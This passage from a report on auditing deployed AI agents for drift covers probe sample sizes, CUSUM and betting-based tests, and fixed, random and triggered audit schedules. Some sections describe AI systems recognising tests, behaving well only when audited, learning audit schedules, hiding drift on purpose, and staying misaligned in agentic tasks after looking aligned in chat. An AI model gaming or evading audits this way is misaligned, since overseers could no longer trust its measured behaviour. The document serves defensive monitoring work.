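Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The harmful training contained no reasoning, so it may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect again. Finally, reasoning moves every version closer to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, though this can't account for a gap of 30 points. Whatever the explanation, an audit run with reasoning on covers only that setting. Providers do change the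 setting, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning.

All this drift came from changing the model's parameters, whereas a persistent agent changes mostly through its memory and context. Kaplan's closest test of that kind of change placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each probe, as if Qwen had written them. Measured self-interest differed by less than 1 point from the result with correct exchanges, but the model left 55 of 790 probes unanswered after the harmful exchanges and none after the correct ones. Kaplan reports this test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden the effects of training, so the result is weak evidence that a bad history does no harm.

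### How many probes an audit needs

Suppose the firm wants to know whether violations of the approval rule have risen from 2 to 5 per cent. It will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's *power*) of detecting the rise if it is real. The difference between the two rates must then be about 2.8 times its standard error: 1.96 to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, and another 0.84 to give the real rise an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar. Kaplan uses the same multiple. The number of probes on each side is

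*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

which for *p*₀ = 0.02 and *p*₁ = 0.05 gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 585.

The firm had fifty probes. By the same formula, an audit with fifty on each side can reliably raise an alarm only when violations reach about 18 per cent. Comparing small rates also takes large samples. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4 from 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

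Running each of the fifty probes twelve times would produce 600 answers, but they would not all be independent. In Kaplan's data, agreement among versions of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three. A threefold increase would raise the requirement from 585 answers to about 1,750. Repeating the probes helps the firm learn how the assistant treats those fifty requests, but reveals little about other kinds of requests.

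### The price of frequent audits

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is tolerable for a test run once a year. If the firm runs 52 independent tests at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent, even if the assistant never changes. Repeated checks on a judge have the same problem.

The usual remedy, a *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5 per cent among the tests, so each weekly test gets about 0.1 per cent. This raises the multiple of the standard error from 2.8 to 4.14, so the firm needs about 1,280 probes on each side.

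| Audits a year | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Probes per side, per audit, after correction | Probes per side, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 585 | 585 |
| 4 | 19% | 830 | 3,300 |
| 12 | 46% | 1,020 | 12,300 |
| 52 | 93% | 1,280 | 66,500 |

The number of probes per audit rises slowly, so most of the annual work comes from repeating the audit. The firm could halve that work by reusing its January answers every week, but the tests would no longer be independent. An unusually good January sample would make every later week look worse by comparison, so false alarms would come in runs.

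The correction also wastes evidence because each test leaves out the earlier weeks' results. Four slightly bad weeks in a row are better evidence of drift than one, but a firm that tests each week separately never combines them.

### Cumulative sums

The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up. The method goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection, and Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using methods of this family on deployed language models. In the form that *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives, the running total after audit *t* is

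*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *δ*),

where *Z*ₜ is the new measurement, *μ*₀ its normal value and *δ* an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so a long good spell doesn't build up credit against a later decline. When it reaches a threshold *h*, the auditor raises an alarm and starts again from zero.

Suppose a firm runs 100 probes a week, expects 2 violations, and wants to detect a rise to 5. It sets the allowance at 1.5, half the difference. Each week it adds the number of violations to a running total and subtracts 3.5, the expected 2 plus the allowance, but never lets the total fall below 0. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. If the weekly counts are 2, 3, 1, 5, 4, 5 and 5, the total goes 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 5, and the alarm sounds in week 7. No single week would have justified an alarm, since an unchanged assistant has five or more violations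 about one week in twenty.

If the probes are independent and the normal rate is exactly 2 per cent, these settings produce a false alarm roughly once in sixteen years. A jump to 5 per cent sets off the alarm after about four weeks on average, or 400 probes. That is a great improvement on 1,280 probes a week, but part of the improvement comes from assuming that the firm knows the normal rate. If the true rate in January was 3 per cent, which would be easy to miss with a sample of 100, false alarms would come more than once a year. A large, careful baseline measurement is therefore worthwhile, and the firm needs to make it only once for each approved version.

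Raising the threshold lengthens the delay somewhat but makes false alarms much rarer. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned long enough. It gives the standard result for totals built from log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better "drift" explains each observation than "no drift". A threshold of log *γ* guarantees an average of at least *γ* observations before a false alarm, so making false alarms ten times rarer means adding only 2.3 to the threshold. CUSUM also suits slow changes. In a small simulation of gradual drift in *GeomHerd* (2026), CUSUM had a median delay of 28 steps, compared with 49 for a chart that judged each step separately and had the same false-alarm rate.

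In Şenol's experiments, accuracy fell before a detector could establish a baseline. Three models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records through conversations of 100 turns, with answers that could be checked exactly. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to about 10 per cent within twenty turns. Signals that took less work to collect did not help. As one model's accuracy collapsed, its repeated replies to the same question became more alike.

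Even with a clean baseline, one conversation provides little evidence of drift. Şenol considers an alarm based on the average of 20 answers from an agent whose normal accuracy is 80 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, accuracy must fall by at least 24 percentage points in one conversation, 10 points across six pooled conversations, or 5 points across eighteen. After a correction for 67 repeated checks, these minimum falls rise to 38, 15 and 9 points. An auditor who can start several copies of an agent from one snapshot could pool their answers in the same way.

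### Tests that permit a look at any time

CUSUM guarantees an average time to a false alarm. An auditor may want a stronger guarantee that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks. Ordinary significance tests can't provide this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking the p-value and stops when it looks significant is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

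An *e-process* solves this by treating evidence as money won by betting. The auditor starts with 1 unit and bets on each probe that the agent has drifted. If it has not, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the auditor's expected total at any stopping point is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/*α* in that case is at most *α*. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less, the auditor raises the alarm at 20 units. The auditor can check the total after every probe, stop early or continue for longer than planned without exceeding that limit.

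For the approval rule, the simplest bet multiplies the winnings after each probe by the probability of the result if the violation rate is 5 per cent, divided by its probability if the rate is 2 per cent. A violation multiplies the winnings by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and a correct answer multiplies them by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the true rate is still 2 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.97, which is 1, so the winnings don't grow on average. If the rate is 5 per cent, the winnings reach 20 after roughly 200 probes on average.

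This simple e-process is slow to detect drift that starts late. After 1,000 probes at the normal rate, with 20 violations, its value has fallen to about five millionths. If the violation rate then rises to 5 per cent, the e-process needs about 750 more probes to return to its starting value of 1. An e-process is therefore well suited to a single question, such as whether the June update changed the assistant, but this simple version is a poor continuous monitor.

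### The behavioural-shift test and its successors

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced betting to this kind of audit. The test gives each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and scores both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which scores distinguish the two models, and bets on the next batch. The auditor can set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes below a chosen size.

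In one study, researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For the model they describe in most detail, their test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 samples, and it detected more distant versions with fewer samples. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. When they compared translation quality between two quite different models, 100 samples were nearly always enough to detect the difference.

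The test has limits that matter for the accounting firm. It needs a score for the behaviour being tested, and Richter and colleagues point out that nobody has a good one for deception. It can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, such as fee disputes. It also needs the baseline model to still be running, so the firm can't use the test after the provider retires that model.

Later tests are cheaper or more flexible. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token and tracks the probabilities that the model assigned to it. The test detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It would alert the firm to an unannounced model update but not to a bad note in the assistant's memory. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a betting test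 for secretly substituted models stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and 68 when it was a distinct model. For the most similar pair of models, it reached no decision within 200 queries.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results, as a person looking for faults would, and sometimes reached a valid conclusion after 20 observations. Passing such an audit shows that the agent is sound only if the auditor was good at finding faults. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply the idea within a single task, testing after each action whether the agent's run is heading for failure.

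*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem of late drift with *e-detectors*, which start a new bet with fresh money at every observation. One version, a form of CUSUM, raises an alarm when the largest of these bets reaches a threshold; another adds the bets together. The threshold has a different meaning here, because setting it at 20 guarantees only an average of at least 20 looks before a false alarm. A firm that looks weekly and wants to average at least a year between false alarms should therefore set it at 52.

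Their method compares new material with a stored sample from before the change, so the old model doesn't need to be running. In their experiments, 30 items were enough to keep false alarms under control. They tested it on AI-drafted clinical notes from a San Francisco hospital, along with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the change faster than those that used a fixed measure. The alarm alone could not have shown that the change was largely an improvement, with doctors reporting better-organised notes and less unnecessary material.

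These guarantees depend on assumptions that a persistent agent can break. Most of the methods treat observations as independent, but an assistant that remembers yesterday's probe may answer today's differently. Xie recommends methods designed for dependent data. For a probe set, a simpler precaution is to give each probe to a fresh copy of the same snapshot.

### When the agent recognises the test

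This statistical care doesn't help if the agent behaves well only during audits. Two judging models gave Kaplan's probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. If the tested models were behaving better when they suspected a test, their answers to the most test-like questions should have drifted less. Kaplan checked this across the 30 self-interest questions and found essentially no correlation between how test-like a question looked and how much the answers drifted.

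Kaplan also counted how often Qwen's written reasoning contained a reference to being tested. This happened on 11 to 15 per cent of probes for the original model and those trained on medical advice, and on 75 per cent when 100 harmful exchanges preceded the probe.

This is only modest reassurance, because the ratings came from other models and measure how test-like the questions look to a judge, not what Qwen recognised. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Nearly all the questions looked like tests and Kaplan had none from real users, which left little room for comparison. Kaplan found no drift in the condition with the most mentions of testing and takes this as a sign that recognition did not shape the results, but a model that behaved better because it had noticed the test would also show no drift. Kaplan acknowledges that the check does not cover a model that hides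 drift on purpose.

Earlier findings are mixed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made that model look aligned in chat tests, but it kept misbehaving in agentic tasks. The second result is more worrying for an office assistant because Kaplan's main experiments used only chat questions.

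A persistent agent may also recognise a test by remembering an earlier one. If the firm sends the same fifty requests through the live assistant every month, the assistant's notes may come to include the invented clients. Testing a snapshot and then discarding it prevents this, but the requests can still look artificial. Kaplan suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use, but has not tried it. Since new probes have no January scores, the firm would have to run each one on both the January snapshot and the current one, which is possible only while the January model remains available.

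## Theory of inspection: fixed, random and triggered audits compared

Even with a reliable audit, the accounting firm has to decide when to run it. Each audit costs money, but an assistant that has drifted does harm every day until somebody notices. Engineers face the same problem with equipment whose failures show up only on inspection, and economists have studied it for restaurants, schools and factories. Their models give definite answers, which depend on whether inspections change the behaviour of those inspected.

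### The best fixed interval

Suppose an audit costs *c* = $200, drift begins at an average rate of *r* = 0.01 a day (once in 100 days), and a drifted assistant does *d* = $400 of harm a day until an audit detects the drift and the firm repairs it. The interval between audits is *T*.

The audits cost *c*/*T* a day. Drift is equally likely to start at any point between two audits, so on average it lasts half an interval, the figure that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives for periodic inspection. Multiplying by the onset rate and the daily harm gives *rdT*/2, so

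cost per day = *c*/*T* + *rdT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*)).

For the firm this is √(400/4), or 10 days. It then spends $20 a day on audits and loses another $20 a day to undetected drift.

The audit interval doesn't need to be exact. Auditing every 5 days or every 20 costs $50 a day, only 25 per cent more than the best schedule. Because the best interval depends on the square root of *r*, the firm would have to misjudge *r* by a factor of four to end up that far off. Nobody knows the onset rate for a new agent, but experience can put a rough upper limit on it. If the firm has watched an assistant closely for 200 days without finding drift, an onset rate above 0.015 a day is unlikely, because the chance of such a long clean run would be less than 5 per cent. At these costs, auditing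 more than about once every eight days would then be hard to justify. For a firm with no such record, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible.

The method goes back to a 1963 paper by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the model, in which a system can fail at any time, only an inspection reveals the failure, and each inspection is perfect, instantaneous and harmless to the system. The inspector minimises the cost of the inspections plus the cost of the time between failure and detection. The model ends at the first detected failure, whereas the firm repairs its assistant and carries on, but when failures are rare both versions give the same interval.

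The formula assumes that drift is rare, that daily harm is constant and that the agent doesn't recover by itself. Rarity matters least here, because even with about a 10 per cent chance of drift per interval, an exact calculation gives a little over 10 days instead of 10. Long gaps are more dangerous if harm grows. If daily harm starts at zero and rises by $80 with each day of drift, the best interval is about 9 days, but doubling that interval adds 67 per cent to the total cost, compared with 25 per cent when harm is constant. If the assistant often overwrites its own bad notes within a few days, the formula overestimates the harm and the firm can audit less often.

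An audit run on a snapshot meets the requirement that inspections be harmless. The cost *c* should include more than the auditor's time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that frequent audits also take up the time of the people who answer questions, find documents and follow up on findings.

So far we have assumed that the assistant is either sound or drifted. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a similar rule for an agent whose reliability moves gradually up and down. Without an audit, the variance of the firm's estimate of that reliability grows by *q* every week. If each unit of variance costs the firm *κ* a week, and sampling error is small, the best interval between audits is √(2*c*/(*κq*)). They trace the logic to Duncan's 1956 work on control charts.

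*q* is hard to estimate. For the job-interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied, the 95 per cent interval for a week's unexplained movement ran from 0.041 to 0.180 standard deviations of the score. The best audit interval is inversely proportional to that figure, so it is uncertain by a factor of more than four. Zhang and Esposito also prove that evaluation is worth nothing if nobody can act on the findings. Slow action is expensive too. If the accounting firm takes a week to repair each drift it detects, the extra harm is more than $20 a day, which is more than it spends on audits.

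### Audits that miss drift

Suppose now that each audit detects drift with probability *p*, independently of earlier audits. The firm needs 1/*p* audits on average to find the drift, so the average delay is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

*T* = √(*c* / (*rd*(1/*p* − 1/2))).

If *p* is one half, which is close to what some real audits have achieved, the interval falls from 10 days to about 5.8. Kaio and Osaki reach the same result by a different method. The total cost rises from $40 to $69 a day. Even with the more frequent audits, drift lasts 8.7 days on average instead of 5.

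The formula also implies that an audit that detects drift half the time is better value than a perfect one only if it costs less than a third as much. A firm that replaced a perfect $200 audit with a $100 version that misses half of all drift would pay $49 a day instead of $40.

All this depends on the misses being independent, which they often aren't. If the probe set contains no fee disputes, next week's audit will miss a fault in handling them just as this week's did. Suppose the audit always finds half of the possible kinds of drift and never finds the other half. Its overall detection rate is still one half, but the best interval is now 14 days, longer than for a perfect audit, because audits can shorten only half the drift. The firm would do better to spend money on new probes than on more frequent audits. To decide whether to audit more often, a firm therefore needs to know both the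 detection rate and whether repeated audits miss the same things.

When audits can miss drift, the firm is also less sure after a clean result that the agent is sound than it was at launch. Kaio and Osaki show that, if failures occur at a constant rate, the interval before the first inspection should be longer than the later intervals, which should all be equal. In one of their examples, with a 10 per cent chance of missing a failure and no false alarms, the first interval is 15.1 units of time and the later ones are 13.4. By the same reasoning, the firm can wait longer after a thorough repair than after an audit that found nothing.

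### What random timing does to the delay

Suppose that the firm makes one audit per 10 days on average but varies the timing. If the audits come at completely random moments, with the same chance of an audit at every instant, the average delay doubles from 5 days to 10. This seems wrong at first, since the average gap between audits is still 10 days. But random audits leave some short gaps and some long ones, and drift is more likely to begin in a long one simply because it takes up more of the calendar. If *G* is the length of a gap, the average delay is

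E[*G*²] / (2E[*G*]),

so for a given average gap, any variation makes the delay longer.

The firm can compromise by dividing the calendar into 10-day windows and auditing at one random moment in each. The variance of the gap is then 100/6, or 16.7, and the average delay is (100 + 16.7)/20, about 5.8 days.

| Timing, averaging one audit per 10 days | Average delay | Chance of waiting over 10 days | Longest delay | Cost per day at the best average interval |
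|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 days | 0% | 10 days | $40 |
| One random moment in each window | 5.8 days | 17% | Almost 20 days | $43 |
| Fully random | 10 days | 37% | No limit | $57 |

In the last column, the firm uses the best average interval for each kind of timing, which is 10 days for a fixed schedule, 9.3 days for a random moment in each window and 7.1 days for completely unpredictable audits. A random moment in each window then costs about 8 per cent more than a fixed schedule, and complete unpredictability costs about 41 per cent more. The proportional differences shrink when audits are unreliable. If each audit in the table detected drift half the time, the average delays would be 15, 15.8 and 20 days respectively.

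Some randomness in audit timing is useful even if the assistant does not react to audits. A firm that always audits on the first of the month might see the assistant only in the quiet period after the month-end rush, when sessions are short and the software seldom compacts them. Choosing a random day in each window removes that bias but slightly increases delay.

### Inspecting to learn and inspecting to motivate

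*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) explains when scheduled inspections are better and when random ones are. In its model, a regulator inspects a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm profits from a good reputation, and each inspection makes its current quality public. The regulator wants full effort from the firm at all times and commits in advance to a rule for timing inspections.

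Effort today pays off only if its effect on quality lasts until the next inspection. The firm therefore keeps working only as long as

E[e^(−*sτ*)] ≥ *θ*,

where *τ* is the time to the next inspection, *s* combines the firm's impatience with the speed at which quality changes, and *θ* is a threshold between 0 and 1 that rises with the cost of effort. Under a fixed schedule the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to make the interval short enough to motivate the firm even then, and for the rest of the interval the incentive is stronger than it needs to be. Random inspections at a constant rate keep the incentive exactly at the threshold all the time. If *θ* is 0.5, fixed inspections can be at most 0.69/*s* apart, while random ones can average 1/*s*, so random timing needs about 31 per cent fewer inspections.

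Varas and colleagues prove that periodic reviews are best when the regulator wants only information, since it knows the firm's quality just after an inspection and would learn almost nothing from another the next day. They also prove that random inspections at a constant rate are best when the regulator wants only to provide incentives. When it wants both, the best policy may be a mixture, with no inspections for a fixed period after each one, some chance of an inspection at the end of that period, and random inspections at a constant rate from then on. Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because the inspections the regulator makes to gather information are then frequent enough to keep the firm working. Random inspections work better when effort is expensive for the firm.

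There is good evidence that people respond to inspections. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which injury rates fell 9.4 per cent at American companies that received random safety inspections, compared with uninspected companies.

Random inspection also requires an inspector who will carry it out. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models an inspector who cannot commit to a plan and would rather save the cost of inspecting. If the dates are fixed, the inspected party notices at once when the inspector skips one. If they are random, a long gap could be bad luck or neglect, and nobody outside can tell which. Predictable inspections are therefore best when the inspector cannot commit, although random ones would be cheaper if the inspector could. Achim and Knoepfle suggest separating the people who plan inspections from those who carry them out, and keeping records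 that others can verify. A small firm could achieve much the same by having a program draw the dates and log whether each audit took place.

The best inspection schedule also depends on the type of work. Achim and Knoepfle describe a result by Ball and Knoepfle (2023), who found that random inspections provide the best incentives when the agent's job is to prevent a breakdown, and predictable ones when it is to achieve a breakthrough. A guard who neglects a power plant may cause an accident that ends the job before a distant inspection arrives. That inspection is therefore a weak deterrent, and the guard needs to face some chance of inspection at every moment. A researcher who does no work never makes the discovery that would end the project, and so will still be there on the inspection date. This makes a fixed date a strong deterrent. Handling clients' mail without a breach of confidence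 is closer to the guard's job, and searching for a new drug is closer to the researcher's.

### Whether an AI agent responds to inspection

These incentive models apply only if the inspected party knows something about the inspections, gains or loses from the result, and can change its behaviour in response. The accounting firm's assistant meets none of these conditions if the firm tests a snapshot of it and then discards the snapshot. The running assistant has no record of the audit, and its future does not depend on the score. The timing of audits then affects only what the firm learns, so a fixed schedule, perhaps with the day chosen at random within each window, is the better choice.

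Telling an agent that it will be audited may not change its behaviour much. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive can affect an agent only by changing what it can do, what it gets or what it believes. In an experiment with 240 runs, two models and 60 office-style tasks, adding incentive wording to the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent. The prompts did not test the threat of an audit, and an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a language model will respond to an expected audit as a business owner responds to an expected inspection.

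An agent that remembers its audits can learn a fixed schedule. If the assistant's notes record that a partner reads the mail log on the first Monday of each month, the assistant could behave differently on that day, even without anything resembling a motive. An agent deliberately hiding something could exploit the schedule in the same way. Random timing helps against such an agent only if the agent also can't recognise an audit when it happens.

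An agent can adapt to audits through training, without any foresight. If a developer trains a model on its audit results, or repeatedly keeps whichever version of the instructions scores best, the process favours behaviour that passes audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies inspection theory to a model and an auditing model that train together. Its method includes hidden random reviews of outputs that the auditor did not flag, so that the people in charge can still see what the auditor misses. In the equilibrium of its basic game, raising the penalty for the model's violations lets the auditor check less often but doesn't make the model behave better. Economists call this the paradox of penalties.

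The incentive models may best fit the people around the agent. A supplier who expects an inspection every January can clean up the assistant's notes in December and neglect them for the rest of the year. An office manager can do the same without any bad intent. A firm that relies on these people to maintain the assistant has good reason to add a few surprise checks to the fixed schedule, even if the assistant behaves the same under both.

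### Audits triggered by events

Both fixed and random schedules ignore what has happened since the last audit, even though the risk of drift is plainly higher at some times than at others. Kaio and Osaki's method allows for this by letting the onset rate *r*(*t*) change over time. The number of audits per day should then be about

√(*r*(*t*)*d* / (2*c*)).

If a model update makes drift four times as likely for a while, the firm should audit twice as often, every 5 days instead of every 10, until the risk subsides. If the risk grows as the agent's notes accumulate, the intervals should shrink. In Kaio and Osaki's example, equipment wears out after 200 units of time on average, and the first three inspection intervals are 123, 77 and 70 units. They also found that schedules from three simpler, approximate methods cost less than half a per cent more than the best schedule, so a firm has little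 reason to calculate the exact one.

*Cadence* (2026) reports a similar benefit from varying the frequency within single programming tasks. A monitoring model inspected a coding agent's work at intervals and gave it guidance. On tasks that the agent had failed without monitoring, inspecting every 3 steps instead of every 15 raised the success rate from 14 to 24 per cent. On tasks that it could already solve, less frequent inspection gave better results. This is supervision during a task, not an audit for drift, but it suggests that inspecting a healthy agent too often can worsen its results as well as cost money.

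In an event-triggered audit, the firm waits for a warning sign before auditing. The case for this comes from control engineering. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) considers a quantity that wanders at random and a controller meant to keep it near zero. A periodic controller acts at fixed intervals. An event-based controller measures the quantity continuously and resets it to zero only when it reaches a distance *D* from zero.

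Suppose the variance of the wandering quantity grows by 1 per unit of time. If the periodic controller resets the quantity to zero every *h* units, the variance averages *h*/2. The event-based controller takes *D*² units on average between resets, so setting *D*² equal to *h* gives both controllers the same average number of resets. The event-based variance is then *D*²/6, or *h*/6, a third of the periodic controller's. A more conventional periodic controller, which applies a constant push until the next measurement, has 4.7 times the variance of the event-based one.

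The periodic controller often acts when the quantity is already close to zero, and acts late when it has moved quickly. Åström and Bernhardsson found that event-based control has a larger advantage when deviations reinforce themselves, as they might if an assistant based new notes on a bad one. Any real system also needs a minimum time between events, because otherwise a noisy alarm could use up a month's allowance of audits in an afternoon. *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* (Henningsson, Johannesson and Cervin, 2008) builds this requirement into its controllers.

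This advantage only partly applies to auditing. The event-based controller needs no resources to monitor, and it monitors the same quantity it controls. The accounting firm can monitor its mail log with little effort, but the log is limited evidence of how the assistant behaves.

### Blind triggers and the scheduled minimum

A trigger cannot detect drift that leaves its signal unchanged, however quickly it reacts when the signal does change. After the assistant wrote its April note about appointment changes, a trigger tied to model updates would not have led to an audit until June. An alarm that counted unapproved messages would have caught the consequences sooner, but it would not detect an assistant becoming curt with elderly clients.

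Audits triggered only by releases would have missed the largest shift in the adjusted score of Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent when it happened. The agent's owner released changes to it on April 12, July 16 and July 29, 2026, but the shift came between interviews dated May 21 and June 1. It was an improvement, and it may have reflected different interviewees or a delayed effect of the April release, but a decline could also have occurred between releases.

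Triggers based on an agent's actions also miss some unsafe behaviour. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a lightweight filter that chose which actions to audit cut audit calls by about 71 per cent, but the share of unsafe runs caught fell from 81.5 to 72.8 per cent. Some misses happened because the logs identified buttons by number and left out their text. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes selective probes for situations that an agent's ordinary logs don't cover.

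A firm with a good trigger still needs scheduled audits, but fewer of them. Suppose the trigger catches three quarters of all drift immediately and never responds to the rest, and each triggered audit examines only whatever set off the alarm. If drift that escapes the trigger begins at a rate of 0.0025 a day, the interval formula gives a full audit every 20 days, half as many scheduled audits as without the trigger. These audits, together with the harm from drift they have not yet found, cost about $20 a day, or $7,300 a year.

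If the firm drops the schedule altogether, drift that the trigger misses continues indefinitely. The average harm is then about $50,000 in the first year alone. The triggered audits cost the same with or without the schedule.

Visible trouble is also a trigger for an audit, but often a slow one. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system that fails at one time and shows symptoms only later, so an inspection in between can find the fault first. The longer the symptoms take to appear, the more useful such an inspection is. At the accounting firm, the April note caused no obvious trouble until July.

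A long run of clean results isn't a good reason to stop inspecting. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies an inspector who learns about risk only by inspecting, in a world that switches unpredictably between high and low risk. An inspector who stops whenever the recent data look safe does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data, because stopping also cuts off new data. When the data are worth using, the best policy is to reduce inspections as the risk seems to fall but never to end them.

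The firm should therefore set a maximum gap between full audits and run extra audits within it when triggered. A triggered audit should postpone the next scheduled full audit only if it was itself a full audit. If the firm responds to an alarm about unapproved messages by checking only the mail log, the next full audit should still take place on its original date.

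## Simulations of audit schedules

Inspection theory gives exact answers only for schedules simple enough to analyse. Researchers can simulate any schedule as often as they like, and because they choose when drift starts, they know the detection delay exactly. They also choose how fast the drift grows, how much an audit can detect and what happens after an alarm, and these choices often determine which schedule does best.

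### Four schedules over twelve rounds

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates an organisation that reports one proportion about its system in each of twelve rounds. The true proportion changes slightly from round to round. In the simplest kind of drift, the reported figure is always 5 percentage points too high. An auditor who examines a round learns the true figure and raises an alarm if the gap is larger than chance would explain. That threshold is about 3 points when the report covers 1,000 cases. Every audit therefore detects this drift, and the delay depends only on when the first audit happens.

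| Schedule | Audited rounds, numbered 0 to 11 | Mean round of detection | Rounds never audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5 | 5.0 | 11 |
| Periodic | 2, 5, 8 and 11 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Random | Any four | 1.3 | 8 |
| Escalation | 4 and 8, but every round after a suspicious result | 4.0 | 4 |

Random audits seem to beat periodic ones here because the two schedules start at different points. The drift is present from round 0, and the periodic schedule always skips rounds 0 and 1. The first of four randomly chosen rounds comes, on average, at (12 + 1)/(4 + 1) − 1 = 1.6, so the random schedule also detected the drift slightly earlier than expected in the 30 runs. If the periodic schedule were equally likely to start in round 0, 1 or 2, it would detect the drift at round 1.0 on average, earlier than the random one. This agrees with inspection theory, in which uneven gaps lengthen the average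 delay.

Escalation detects the drift late because its first audit is in round 4. It then audits every remaining round, so only four rounds go unaudited and the total misreporting in unaudited rounds is half that of the periodic schedule. This takes eight audits, compared with four under the periodic schedule. The advantage also depends on the drift going uncorrected after detection, as it does in the benchmark. If the organisation corrected its figures as soon as it detected the drift, the misreporting would last two rounds under the periodic schedule and four under escalation. A firm that corrects the drift it finds therefore benefits more from an early first audit than from frequent audits after a late one.

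The simulation also shows that reducing false alarms can delay detection. When the reports were honest but noisy, four periodic audits produced at least one false alarm in 16.5 per cent of runs, and a Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4 per cent. The correction didn't delay detection of the constant 5-point drift, which was large enough to pass the stricter test. But when the size of the gap varied at random, the correction delayed detection under the periodic schedule from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

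Disclosing the exact schedule removes its value against an auditee that responds to it.

Burnat and Davidson base the length of a round on the six-month reporting cycle in the European Union's Digital Services Act, so their twelve rounds represent six years. The calculation doesn't use the length of a round, so the table would be the same if a round lasted a day.

### Waiting until there is more to find

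In that benchmark the drift has its full size from the start and no audit misses it. Often drift starts small and the auditor sees only a sample. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling*, studied this problem for a company that stores data on somebody else's computers and wants to know whether the data are intact. If *c* of 1,000 blocks of data are corrupted, an audit of *s* randomly chosen blocks finds at least one of them with probability of about

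1 − (1 − *c*/1000)*ˢ*.

For a sample of 100, the formula gives a 39 per cent chance of finding the corruption when 5 blocks are corrupted and a 92 per cent chance when 25 are. It allows the auditor to pick the same block twice; without repeats, the chances are 41 and 93 per cent. An auditor who waits for the corruption to spread is much more likely to find it on any one visit.

Lin and colleagues trained a program to exploit this by choosing, at each audit, how many blocks to check and how long to wait before the next audit, from 1 to 14 time steps. It used about 83 per cent fewer resources than checking 100 blocks at every step. When blocks were corrupted, 7.5 per cent of its audits missed the corruption, compared with half of the frequent audits. But the average detection delay rose from 2.0 steps to 9.1. Another learned schedule missed corruption in 5.1 per cent of such audits, with a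 delay of 14.7 steps.

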